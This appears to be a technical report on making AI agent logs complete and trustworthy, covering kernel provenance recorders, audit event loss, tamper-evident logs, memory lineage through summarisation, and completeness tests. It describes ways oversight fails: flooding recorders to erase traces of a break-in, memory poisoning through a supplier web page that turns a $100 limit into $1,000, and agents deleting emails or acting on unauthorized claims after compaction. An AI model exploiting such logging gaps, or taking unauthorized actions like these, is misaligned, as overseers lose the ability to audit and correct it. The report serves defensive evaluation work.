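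The researchers also check that the records are accurate. A program reads the kernel's source code and works out what each hook should add to the provenance graph, a network of entities and activities joined by relations like those in PROV. It then identifies the hooks that each system call can reach and builds a model of the whole call. The researchers compare these models by hand with what they expect, which requires considerable knowledge of the Linux kernel. The program repeats the analysis as the kernel and CamFlow change.

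The analysis assumes that the whole kernel is trustworthy when the machine starts, since any code loaded into the kernel can alter its memory. Pasquier and colleagues also assume, without a formal proof, that CamFlow puts events in the right order. The analysis covers only whether an event reaches a hook, not whether the record then gets from the hook to the disk.

Whenever an object that has already sent information receives more, CamFlow makes a new version of it. This keeps later events from appearing to cause earlier ones, and it would separate the $100 and $1,000 versions of preferences.md much as the PROV record did. But CamFlow can't determine which information a program used. If a program reads one file and then writes another, CamFlow records a flow of information between them, so the graph can contain flows that never happened.

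### ProvMark's tests of three recorders

Source code analysis shows what a recorder should capture. Chan and colleagues built ProvMark to test what recorders actually capture, one system call at a time. This is difficult because even a one-line program makes many other system calls as it starts and ends, which fill the recorder's graph with irrelevant activity.

ProvMark therefore compiles two almost identical programs. The foreground program makes the call under test, and the background program does everything except that call. ProvMark runs each program several times with the recorder on, picks two runs of that program whose graphs have the same shape, and discards details that differ between them, such as timestamps. It then looks for the background graph inside the foreground graph and removes it. The remaining part of the graph is what the recorder captured about the call. If nothing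 remains, ProvMark has found no trace of the call in the recorder's output.

Chan and colleagues tested 44 calls from 22 families, out of more than 300 that Linux supports, on three recorders in roughly their default configurations. SPADE builds its graph mainly from Linux Audit, the logging system that comes with Linux. OPUS intercepts programs' calls to a standard software library. CamFlow uses the kernel's security hooks. ProvMark couldn't test *exit* and *kill*, because a program always exits and a killed program doesn't end normally. Nor could it reliably observe CamFlow's record of *close*. Leaving those cases out, the result was empty for 12 calls with SPADE, 11 with OPUS and nine with CamFlow. These are some of the differences:

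| Action | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Rename a file | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Create a symbolic link (a file that points to another) | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Change a file's owner by name | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Create a pipe (a channel between programs) | Not recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
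| Copy data from one pipe to another | Not recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Create a special file with *mknodat* | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

*mknodat* was the only call that all three recorders missed, so combining them would have covered nearly every call tested. Some gaps were deliberate, since OPUS omits reads and writes by default and SPADE records certain calls only if they change something. Other problems were bugs. One SPADE filter for merging repeated reads and writes had no effect because it looked for property names that SPADE didn't use. SPADE's developers have since fixed it.

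A recorder can also capture an event but lose its connection to others. When one program starts another with the call *vfork*, SPADE shows the new process without a link to its parent. The parent pauses until the new process ends, and Linux Audit reports a call only after the call finishes, so SPADE receives the child's actions before the call that created the child. If a harness started a script this way, the graph could show the script's edits without linking them to the agent.

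The three recorders also represent the same event differently. For a renamed file, SPADE draws two nodes, one for each name, and connects them. OPUS draws about a dozen. CamFlow attaches the new name to the file, and the old name doesn't appear in the result. Renames matter for preferences.md because some search-and-replace tools, including the Unix program sed in its in-place mode, write the new text to a temporary file and rename it over the original. An evaluator who searched the graph only for writes to preferences.md would miss such a change even if the recorder had captured every call.

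None of these graphs can be called correct, because nobody has defined a correct graph. Chan and colleagues note that mainstream systems such as Linux have no complete formal model from which to derive one. In their results, "ok" means that the recorder's own developers accepted the graph. ProvMark is therefore better at exposing omissions than at confirming accuracy. It also covers only short, predictable sequences of calls, and most of its tests use calls that succeed. It can't yet handle programs that do several things at once, as agents often do.

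### Full buffers and lost events

An event can pass through a hook and still never reach the log. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens in Linux Audit. When a program makes a system call that matches the audit rules, the kernel puts a record in a memory buffer and lets the program continue. Background processes later move the records to disk. If records arrive faster than these processes can move them, the buffer fills up and the kernel discards new records.

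Bansal and colleagues tested Linux Audit with ArduPilot, an autopilot program, on a small Raspberry Pi computer. ArduPilot's main control loop can run up to 400 times a second. Linux Audit lost records when the loop ran 200, 300 and 400 times a second, even though they had raised the buffer's limit from the default of 8,192 records to 50,000. With even larger buffers, the machine crashed or froze.

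More powerful computers have the same problem. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran postmark, a test that imitates the file activity of a mail server. CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions they counted, and another research recorder, ProvBPF, lost about 98%. They then added pauses to the test to find out whether speed was the cause. The losses shrank, but CamFlow captured everything only when the test ran roughly ten times slower. The bottleneck was the program that writes CamFlow's records to disk, which was using all the processor time it could get. The analysis of hook placement doesn't cover that program.

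These losses also cast doubt on published speed figures, because a recorder can look fast when it is recording little. When Sekar and colleagues ran postmark without pauses, CamFlow slowed it by roughly as much as CamFlow's developers had reported, but CamFlow was dropping most of the events.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, argue that the usual design either loses records or slows other programs. One central program processes the records of every process on the machine. If the operator limits its resources, it drops records when one process generates too many. Otherwise, it takes processor time from everything else. In their tests, the commercial recorder Sysdig dropped about a third of events on machines with one processor core and over 98% on machines with 32. Recorders designed to keep every event slowed three common applications by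 up to 59.1% on average.

An attacker can exploit the first choice without special privileges. Jiang and colleagues flooded one web application with requests to generate huge numbers of records, then broke into a second application on the same server. They counted an attack as successful if the recorder kept no trace of the break-in's control connection. The attack succeeded in all 120 attempts against each of Sysdig and Linux Audit, and in 107 of 120 against a third recorder, LTTng. Enlarging the buffers to the maximum didn't solve the problem, since records that keep arriving faster than they can be processed eventually fill a buffer of any size.

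Sekar and colleagues found that Linux Audit lost nothing but made their tests five to eight times slower, while Jiang and colleagues found that it dropped nearly everything under a heavy load. The results may differ because Sekar and colleagues used single-threaded tests and tuned each recorder for its best performance, whereas Jiang and colleagues deliberately flooded theirs. An evaluator therefore has to measure a recorder's capture rate with the actual settings and workload.

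Newer designs such as NoDrop, built by Jiang and colleagues, reduce the conflict. NoDrop makes each thread (a separately scheduled part of a program) process its own records with its own share of the machine's resources, so a program that generates too many records slows only itself. In the tests, NoDrop lost no events and slowed applications by an average of 6.58% compared with a machine without auditing.

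eAudit instead makes each record cheaper to handle. On a 12-core machine, adding a record to the shared buffer takes about 0.8 microseconds and waking the program that empties it takes about 2.9. Paying both costs for every system call limits a recorder to a few hundred thousand calls per second. eAudit collects 100 records before adding them to the shared buffer as one message, and wakes the program once every eight messages. The average cost per call falls to

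0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds

eAudit lost nothing in tests with up to 17 million calls per second. But batching means that records spend longer in memory, where an intruder who takes over the machine can erase them. With N processor cores, p records per message and w messages between wake-ups, up to (N + w)p records can be waiting. With 12 cores and eAudit's settings, that is 2,000. To limit the risk, eAudit sends records of the most sensitive calls, such as starting a program, straight to the log. *HardLog* is stricter and doesn't let a rare, security-critical event proceed until a separate device has secured its record, but it handles frequent, less critical events in batches.

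Another approach is to write fewer records. Ellipsis, a system built by Bansal and colleagues, learns the sequences of calls that a program normally repeats and replaces each matching sequence with a single record. With ArduPilot, it lost nothing at any speed and shrank the log by 80%. An autopilot repeats the same few steps, but a coding agent's commands vary much more from task to task, so Ellipsis would probably save less with a coding agent.

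Losses under load make the capture rate depend on what the agent does. Sysdig recorded most of the activity when Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, which mainly uses the processor, but it dropped most events in file-heavy tests that used many cores. A model that tends to search or unpack thousands of files could therefore have a lower capture rate than one that works through a few, even in the same harness. Comparing the two models' observed unsafe rates would then raise the ranking problem described earlier.

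### Hash chains and tamper-evident logs

In a hash chain, like those of the Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS, the logger computes each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is record number i and H is the hash function. Changing one old record changes its hash and every hash after it. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the auditor needs either a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere or a secret that the intruder doesn't have.

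*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes loggers that use a secret key. For each new record, the authors' logger, Nitro, computes a tag from the current key, the record and the previous tag. It then derives a new key and overwrites the old one. An auditor who has the starting key can recompute every later key and tag and compare the final tag with the machine's. An intruder who takes control after record 500 finds only the key for record 501, so they can't produce valid tags for altered versions of the first 500.

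Two earlier loggers show why it matters how tags are stored. KennyLoggings keeps a separate tag for each record, which helps the auditor find the altered one. But it stores the tags unencrypted, so an intruder can delete the latest records and restore the tag that was current before they were added, and the shortened log will pass the check. QuickLog2 avoids this by keeping one combined tag for a batch, but the auditor can't tell from a failed check which record changed. Nitro also keeps a combined tag, and occasionally saves an encrypted copy so that the auditor can narrow down where the change occurred.

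All of this protects only the records that the logger received and signed. If a program makes 1,000 system calls and an overloaded buffer drops 980 of the records before the logger signs them, the auditor's check still succeeds because the tags on the remaining 20 are valid. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 98% in existing tamper-evident loggers under heavy load, while Nitro's losses in their tests were close to zero. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that slow logging kept protected audit systems from creating entries for the vast majority of attack events.

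If the kernel numbered events at the hook, before any could be dropped, gaps in the numbering would show that events had been lost. But an event that never passed through a hook would not get a number, so its absence would leave no gap.

Tamper-evidence also covers only records created before an intruder gains full control of the machine, including those of the break-in. Zhao and colleagues still count a log as unaltered if the intruder changed only later records, because by then the intruder can decide what the logger receives. Signing can also slow the machine down. When Pasquier and colleagues tested a scheme that signs the provenance graph at every system call, the Postmark benchmark took 78% longer than on an ordinary machine, compared with 14% longer for recording alone.

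### What a kernel can see of an agent

Without help from the harness, a kernel recorder would cover several of an agent's write paths, including shell commands, hooks, background jobs and other agents on the same machine. On Tuesday, a recorder like CamFlow could link the network connection to the downloaded script, the script to the process that ran it, and that process to the new version of preferences.md. Kernel recorders can also work for agents in sandboxes, since Jiang and colleagues ran NoDrop on a database in Docker containers, a common form of sandbox.

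The kernel's record would probably not include the new spending limit. eAudit logs the details of each system call except the data that a program reads or writes, and NoDrop cuts off any value longer than 80 bytes. An evaluator could preserve the text by copying the file each time the kernel records a change. But the kernel handles the text as bytes, so its record wouldn't show what the change meant.

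The assumption that information flows from everything a program reads to everything it later writes also causes more trouble with agents. A short script may read one file and write another, but a harness may run for days and handle every web page, message and model output. After several days, a kernel-level graph could link each new note to hundreds of pages, most of them unrelated. Pasquier and colleagues suggest reducing such false links by also recording how information moves inside the program. For an agent, that means the harness has to keep its own records.

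The harness's records are also necessary for changes that never leave its memory. A harness can shorten a conversation, or leave part of it out of the next prompt, without making a system call that identifies the change. The request reaches the kernel only when the harness sends it to the model, and by then the harness has usually encrypted it. A kernel log of Claude Code during the reasoning bug would have shown requests leaving the machine, perhaps smaller than usual, but not that the model's earlier reasoning was missing.

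The kernel also cannot observe changes on a provider's model servers. CamQuery can combine records from several machines by matching the network packets that pass between them, but each machine has to run a recorder that the others can trust.

Finally, CamQuery assumes that nobody restores the machine to an earlier state. Pasquier and colleagues give the example of a rule that nobody who has read Coca-Cola's recipe may read Pepsi's. Restoring the machine to a point before the first reading would let the same person read the second recipe. Evaluators restore sandboxes routinely, and CamFlow stores part of a file's history with the file, so resetting the disk can reset that history too. Evaluators need to keep the log outside the sandbox and record each reset as an event.

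## Can the origin of a memory be followed after it is summarised or merged?

A harness can record the full text of every change to an agent's memory without showing where that text came from. A copied sentence is easy to trace because the same words appear in the source. But when a model compacts a conversation or consolidates old notes, it writes new sentences from many sources, and the output doesn't show which source each part came from.

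### A user's rule and a web page in one summary

Suppose a user tells a purchasing assistant, "Ask me before spending more than $100." Later, the assistant opens a supplier's web page containing the sentence "Orders under $1,000 don't need approval", which refers to the supplier's credit checks. When the context window fills up, a model writes a summary that includes "The user wants to approve large purchases. Orders under $1,000 don't need approval." That night, a consolidation job turns the summary into the long-term memory "Ask the user before spending more than $1,000."

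A thorough log would contain all of these texts, the time of each rewrite and the model that wrote it. It could also list every message in the model's prompt, perhaps several hundred. That is enough for PROV's *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* relations but not for *wasDerivedFrom*. The links that explain the memory connect parts of the texts:

```
user message, "ask me before spending"  ->  summary, sentence 1  ->  memory, "ask the user before spending"
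web page, "orders under $1,000"         ->  summary, sentence 2  ->  memory, "more than $1,000"
user message, "more than $100"          ->  dropped at compaction
```

The dropped figure needs its own entry because no later text was derived from it. If the summary had left out the user's whole rule, no link from any later text would lead back to that rule.

| Later question | What the record has to contain |
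|---|---|
| Did the user set the $1,000 limit? | A link from that part of the memory to its source, and what the source had the authority to decide |
| Did the user's own rule survive? | The rules in force before each rewrite, and which of them the new text kept |
| What else is affected if the page is malicious? | Links from the page to everything derived from it |
| Is the summary accurate? | The original text |
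| Did the page cause a later purchase? | The memories the assistant read before the purchase, and ideally a rerun without the page |

Finding everything that came from the page means following the links forward. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which proposes a way to erase agent memories, defines the set to erase as

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

Here Φ is the set of items someone wants to remove, and Anc(o) is everything that object o came from, directly or indirectly. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent a new door code on Monday, and the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. Erasing only the message would leave the summary, the fact and the profile, which were all derived from it.

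Links are of little use if the harness has discarded the text they point to. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a design for a database of agent runs, needs the original history to check a memory against its evidence. Shah and Kathrotia add that a harness should keep a message for as long as any memory derived from it exists.

A link also doesn't show that the source justifies the memory. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing. In the example, the supplier's page influenced the memory, but it wasn't evidence of what the user wanted.

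### Rules that compaction drops

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often compaction drops side constraints, which are a user's instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force for the rest of the session. The team asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterward, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so having a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

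In the main test, the team inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and online research. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none, one of which keeps only the last five turns. GPT-5.4-mini did best overall, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the test.

For chat and tool use, the team built the histories by joining shorter conversations, which may make an early rule seem irrelevant during compaction. But constraints were also lost from real coding-agent runs, where they came from the original bug reports. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints in those runs. In tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens but was less than 40% at 100,000. Testing compaction only on short sessions could therefore miss most of the problem.

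### Claims that gain authority

The $1,000 limit in the example illustrates a different failure, in which a claim survives but the restrictions on its use don't. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as the city where the user lives, but in one the user states it, while in the other it comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories, following seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

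In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one memory gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it dropped all 350 claims that lacked the user's authority. Among the 48, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 44.3% of cases. On average across all 49, 17.8% of the claims were stored with too much authority and 74.0% never reached memory, so about two-thirds of the claims that did reach memory (17.8 out of 26.0) had too much authority. The study tested instructions for writing memories rather than complete products, so these rates may not apply to the products.

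Zhan and colleagues then tested whether the lost information affects what agents do. They gave agents a memory and a task that required the value in it, which the agent was allowed to use only if the user had stated it:

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
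| The claim alone, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source described, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim alone, labeled by the least authoritative source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When agents were given only the claim, they acted about equally often whether or not the user had stated it. Describing the source in words helped a little, but adding a separate label for what the claim could authorize helped much more.

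### Ways to keep the links

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve this information through a rewrite:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each segment of text | The harness marks the message as the user's and the page as untrusted | The summary mixes both and needs a label of its own |
| A separate list of the user's rules | The $100 rule survives | The list doesn't explain where the rest of the summary came from |
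| Separate summaries of trusted and untrusted text | The $1,000 sentence stays in the untrusted summary | Consolidation can merge the summaries later |
| Placeholders for old tool results | The page leaves the prompt, and no model rewrites it | The agent still writes new text for long-term memory |
| Lineage for each claim | "$1,000" links to the page | Something has to work out the links, usually a model |

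A list of rules is the simplest remedy to add. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, extract any constraints and attach them to each summary. This preserved 90–95% of the constraints in the three main scenarios. Placeholders may also reduce performance very little. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which placeholders matched model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified and were cheaper.

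Labels and links have to come from the harness, because an attacker can write a false source into a web page. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call the harness had made prevented this. An attacker can still target a model that assigns labels, because the model has to read the untrusted text.

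### Signed derivation records in MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines derivation links with signatures. For each new memory, it records the writer, a hash of the source data, a hash of the prompt at that moment, and the earlier entries in the prompt. It gives each earlier entry a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new text. The writer signs the record, and an append-only log of hashes makes later tampering detectable.

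The signature establishes who wrote an entry, which for a summary is often the agent itself. It doesn't reveal that the agent was paraphrasing an attacker's page. MemLineage therefore calculates trust from the links, on a scale from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page):

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

Here w(p, c) is the weight of the link from an earlier entry p to the new entry c, and τ is a threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so an entry takes the worst trust level among its strongly linked parents. If a chain starts from an untrusted source and every link is strong, the system marks every later entry in the chain as untrusted. It can then refuse a sensitive action, such as a payment, that depends on a marked entry.

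The result depends on the weights and the threshold. Suppose the message and the page are both parents of the memory in the example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 because the page supplied only the number. With a threshold of 0.3, the memory counts as trusted, and the assistant can spend $900 without asking. With a threshold of 0.1, the memory gets the page's level of 3. A source can contribute very little text and still supply the part that matters, as the page does here with the number.

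*LMLineage* (2026) has a similar limitation. It divides each sentence's origin into percentages, for example 72% from the user's prompt and 28% from the model. Percentages alone don't show which part of the sentence came from which source, so a sentence could come almost entirely from the user but take its spending limit from a stranger.

Tracing a long chain of rewrites requires a low threshold for link weight. Ouyang and Hou model a chain in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 works for only the first four rewrites. If no link is strong enough, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. An attacker who tricks the weighting model into giving low scores can exploit this default. Operators can reverse the default, but then the system will raise more false alarms.

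In a scripted test, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack that Ouyang and Hou tried. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer. The test gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1, the simplest weighting, so it doesn't show whether a model can pick out the sources that mattered. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models, in which an agent summarized an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unsafe call in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although the upper bound of the 95% interval for that rate is 16%.

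### When all memory becomes untrusted

Giving every source full weight is cautious, but it can soon mark nearly all of an agent's memory as untrusted. Suppose each segment of a conversation has an independent 2% chance of being untrusted. A summary of 50 segments then has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of including at least one untrusted segment, and a memory that merges five such summaries has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99% chance. An agent that mostly browses the web would reach that point sooner.

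Once every memory has the same label, the label no longer distinguishes the user's rule from the supplier's sentence. Zhan and colleagues tested this case by giving each memory the label of the least authoritative source in its conversation. Unauthorized actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorized ones. An evaluator who reported only the unauthorized actions would miss that this method reduced them by blocking almost everything.

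More selective labels can avoid this. Zhan and colleagues tested a complete pipeline in which a model chose the message that best supported each memory, and fixed rules turned that message's source into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed authorized actions went from 139 to 140. But choosing one main source is risky when a memory's wording comes from the user and its number comes from a web page. Only one of the study's seven types of test case mixed evidence from the user and a tool.

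Unlike a control, which has to allow or refuse an action, a log doesn't need a single label. If the log also keeps the weaker links and the method used to weight them, an evaluator can use a low threshold to find everything that might have come from the page and a higher one to find what probably did.

### Can a record-level database hold an evolving memory?

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that the difficulty lies in stores that create, read, update and delete one record at a time. They propose six conditions for a correct memory:

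1. Queries return the current value unless they ask for history.
2. Changes follow the memory's policies, and no revision makes an outdated value appear current.
3. A change to one item triggers a check of the items that depend on it.
4. Revision and forgetting preserve the provenance of anything still reachable.
5. Active memory stays within a size limit, and archived content remains recoverable.
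6. Every retrieval updates the importance score of the items it uses, which protects them from being forgotten.

Orogat and Mansour conclude that no record-level system can meet these conditions, whatever its storage model. Part of their argument is persuasive, because every record can be valid while the memory as a whole has lost the user's rule. But their conclusion depends on how they define the conditions and the systems. The sixth condition makes reading a kind of writing, so any store with read-only retrieval fails automatically. They describe their supporting observations as "structural claims, not theorems", and none of these observations shows that record-level stores must lose provenance.

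Orogat and Mansour's prototype runs on Kuzu, an existing graph database, and updates the importance scores in the same transaction as the read. Their argument therefore rules out stores that offer only bare operations on single records, but not ordinary databases with extra rules and links. *MemTX* (2026) describes a design of this kind. Each record has a source, an authority weight and links to the records it came from, and the system includes a step for repairing memory after someone retracts a belief. Orogat and Mansour don't report a test comparing their prototype with other systems.

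An evaluator may also prefer a memory that fails the sixth condition, because if every read changes the memory, a test question alters the state under test. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by asking their questions in read-only mode.

### How complete does lineage have to be?

A lineage record with gaps may still prevent some harm. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) measured this in simulations of a company whose departments share a memory of computed results. Suppose the finance department computes a list of high-value customers from their incomes. Marketing isn't allowed to see incomes, so it shouldn't receive the list either. The system records which database columns went into each result and withholds the result if the requester lacks permission for any sensitive column on record.

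| | Database with 5 tables | Database with 8 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate without lineage checks | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| Leak rate with half of the columns recorded | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| Share of columns recorded when measured leaks reached zero | 75% | 90% |

Recording half of the lineage gave little protection in the smaller database. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend recording at least 90%, but the leak rates depend on their simulated workload, and finding no leaks in the simulation doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

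Sangaraju and Vissa's lineage tool reads the column names in each database query, and it can miss a sensitive column behind a view (a saved query with its own name) or inside a stored procedure. If the tool fails, the system treats the result as maximally sensitive, which they say limits the damage to excessive blocking. But the tool can process a query on a view without an error, so nothing would trigger this precaution. The check also misses a risk score computed from income unless the lineage record lists income as the score's source.

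The 75–90% range applies to database columns and hasn't been tested as a target for summaries of free text, which have no column names to extract. Losses in text can also build up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite independently preserves 90% of the links, about 59% remain after five (0.9⁵). To keep 90% after five rewrites, each one would have to preserve about 98%.

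## How can an evaluator test whether a log is complete?

A target such as recording 90% of an agent's lineage is useful only if an evaluator can measure how much of it a log has captured. This requires a count of the events that occurred, which must come from outside the log. The evaluator can measure completeness exactly in a test run whose events are known, but has to estimate it in any other run.

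### Five measures

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define measures of how well a record supports an audit. Five of them concern completeness:

- The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all.
- Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record contains for those actions.
- Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that a reader can identify from the record.
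- Gap burden is the total length of the phases that a reader can't identify, in steps or in time.
- The structural policy decidability rate is the share of machine-checkable rules for which the record settles whether the agent complied.

The action coverage rate and record fidelity resemble the capture rate and fidelity defined earlier, but they count actions rather than changes to state.

Every step in this invented run needs four fields: what happened, who or what did it, when, and where the data came from.

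| Step | Phase | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant downloads a script | Work | 4 |
| 2. The assistant runs the script | Work | 4 |
| 3. The script edits preferences.md | Work | 0 |
| 4. The harness compacts the conversation | Compaction | 0 |
| 5. The assistant asks the user to approve a purchase | Approval | 3 |
| 6. The user answers | Approval | 0 |
| 7. The assistant buys a ticket | Purchase | 4 |
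| 8. The assistant saves a note to memory | Purchase | 2 |

Suppose the assistant must follow three rules: download scripts only from approved sites, buy something only after the user agrees, and never save text from websites to memory. An evaluator can use the log to check only the download rule, because it doesn't record the user's answer or the source of the note.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
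|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 5/8 | 62.5% |
| Record fidelity | (4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2)/(5 × 4) | 85% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 3/4 | 75% |
| Gap burden | The compaction | 1 step |
| Policy decidability rate | 1/3 | 33% |

The script's edit doesn't add to the gap burden, because a reader can still tell that the assistant was working at that point. A log can therefore have a low gap burden and still be missing changes.

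The rule about purchases illustrates a proposition that Nian and colleagues prove. If deciding a rule requires a certain set of fields, and one of those fields is missing from the record of every step that could help decide the rule, the result is "undecidable". This is because the recorded fields, taken together, can't include the whole required set if one required field is never recorded. For the purchase rule, logging more tool calls wouldn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether the user said yes.

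The proposition depends on how someone lists the required fields. Proving a violation can take fewer fields than proving compliance. For example, if the log showed that the assistant bought the ticket before it asked, the violation would be clear without the user's answer. The decidability rate also depends on which rules the evaluator includes, so adding rules that are easy to decide raises it. Nian and colleagues don't say what values are good enough, and they haven't yet measured a deployed system on all their dimensions at once.

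A more basic difficulty is that calculating the action coverage rate requires the true number of actions. The table lists all eight steps only because the run is invented. An evaluator who counted the steps in the log would find five, all recorded, and report 100%. An empty log would also score 100% by this method, because the rate is defined as 1 when a run contains no relevant actions.

### A score based on the log alone

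*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) checks a log for 12 kinds of evidence, which avoids the need for a true list of events. These include the exact model version, the tools and permissions, and the identity of the grader. Each kind counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the sufficiency score is the average.

| Input | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
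|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding session | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of web research, with a judge's verdict | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log made with a stand-in for a model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Synthetic log in Inspect's style | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The two public logs have the same score but different faults. The coding log doesn't identify a grader. The research log does, but it is missing some of its raw messages and tool calls. A list of the missing evidence is therefore more useful than the score.

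Solozobov also checked whether the logs would let someone rerun a recorded decision with one condition changed, such as a permission. No log met the requirements for this. For instance, none of the three real logs fully identified the model version. The software checks only some of the six requirements in the design, so even a log that passed might not support a rerun.

Four logs, one of them synthetic, are too few to show how common these gaps are. The donors of the public logs never meant them as evidence for a safety claim. Solozobov alone chose the 12 kinds of evidence, and up to two of them come from the operator or the scoring software rather than the log. The score also counts kinds of evidence rather than events, so a log that lost half of its tool calls might still get the same score.

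### Replaying the log between two snapshots

An evaluator can look for lost changes by rebuilding the agent's state from the log:

1. Take a snapshot of the agent's whole state before the run.
2. Take another at the end.
3. Apply the logged changes, in order, to a copy of the first snapshot.
4. Compare the result with the final snapshot.

If the replay is exact, any difference between its result and the final snapshot comes from a change that the log omits or records wrongly. For preferences.md, replaying a log of memory-tool calls gives a limit of $100, while the final snapshot contains $1,000. The test reveals the script's edit even if nobody had considered that scripts could write to the file.

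The replay has to apply recorded results instead of producing new ones. A model asked the same question twice may write different notes, and the evaluator would mistake the difference for a missing record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording model outputs, clock readings, random choices and the results of external calls as events, and rerunning only deterministic code.

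*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of replay in a simulated world where agents move around, share objects and form memories. In 12 scripted runs, the replayed state matched all 156 snapshots. The log for each time step begins before the simulation advances any unfinished actions, so it includes changes that happen before an agent's next decision. But the snapshots leave out the world's fixed configuration, some separate text logs, and the state of the models and the random-number generator, so the result doesn't cover changes to any of these.

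An omission from the snapshots can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued from it with a fixed script instead of a model. The five continuations always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

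The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies all differed from the original run in the same way. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. Their snapshot check had caught all 45 single-field edits they made to test it, but it could detect changes only in fields that the snapshot included. The final task grade was also the same in every case, so comparing only grades would not have revealed the error. Comparing the copies with each other would have missed it too, so an evaluator has to compare at least one copy with the original run.

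Like any comparison of snapshots, replay misses a change that someone undoes before the next snapshot, for instance if the script restored the $100 limit after the purchase. Taking a snapshot after every tool call shortens the period in which this can happen. An evaluator also can't tell from a mismatch who made the missing changes or how many there were, since ten unrecorded edits to one line leave a single difference.

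### Making test writes

To measure the capture rate of a particular write path, an evaluator can make changes through it and count how many reach the log:

1. List the write paths, such as the memory tool, shell scripts, compaction and settings.
2. Make a known number of changes through each, with a unique piece of text in every one.
3. Search the log for each piece of text.
4. Check which of the necessary fields each entry contains.

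Suppose an evaluator makes 60 test writes with the memory tool and 60 with scripts, and the harness logs all 60 memory-tool writes but only 12 of the script writes. The estimated capture rate for scripts is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. The log missed no memory-tool writes, so by the rule of three its true miss rate for them is at most about 3/60, or 5%, and its capture rate is at least about 95%. ProvMark works in a similar way, testing one system call at a time.

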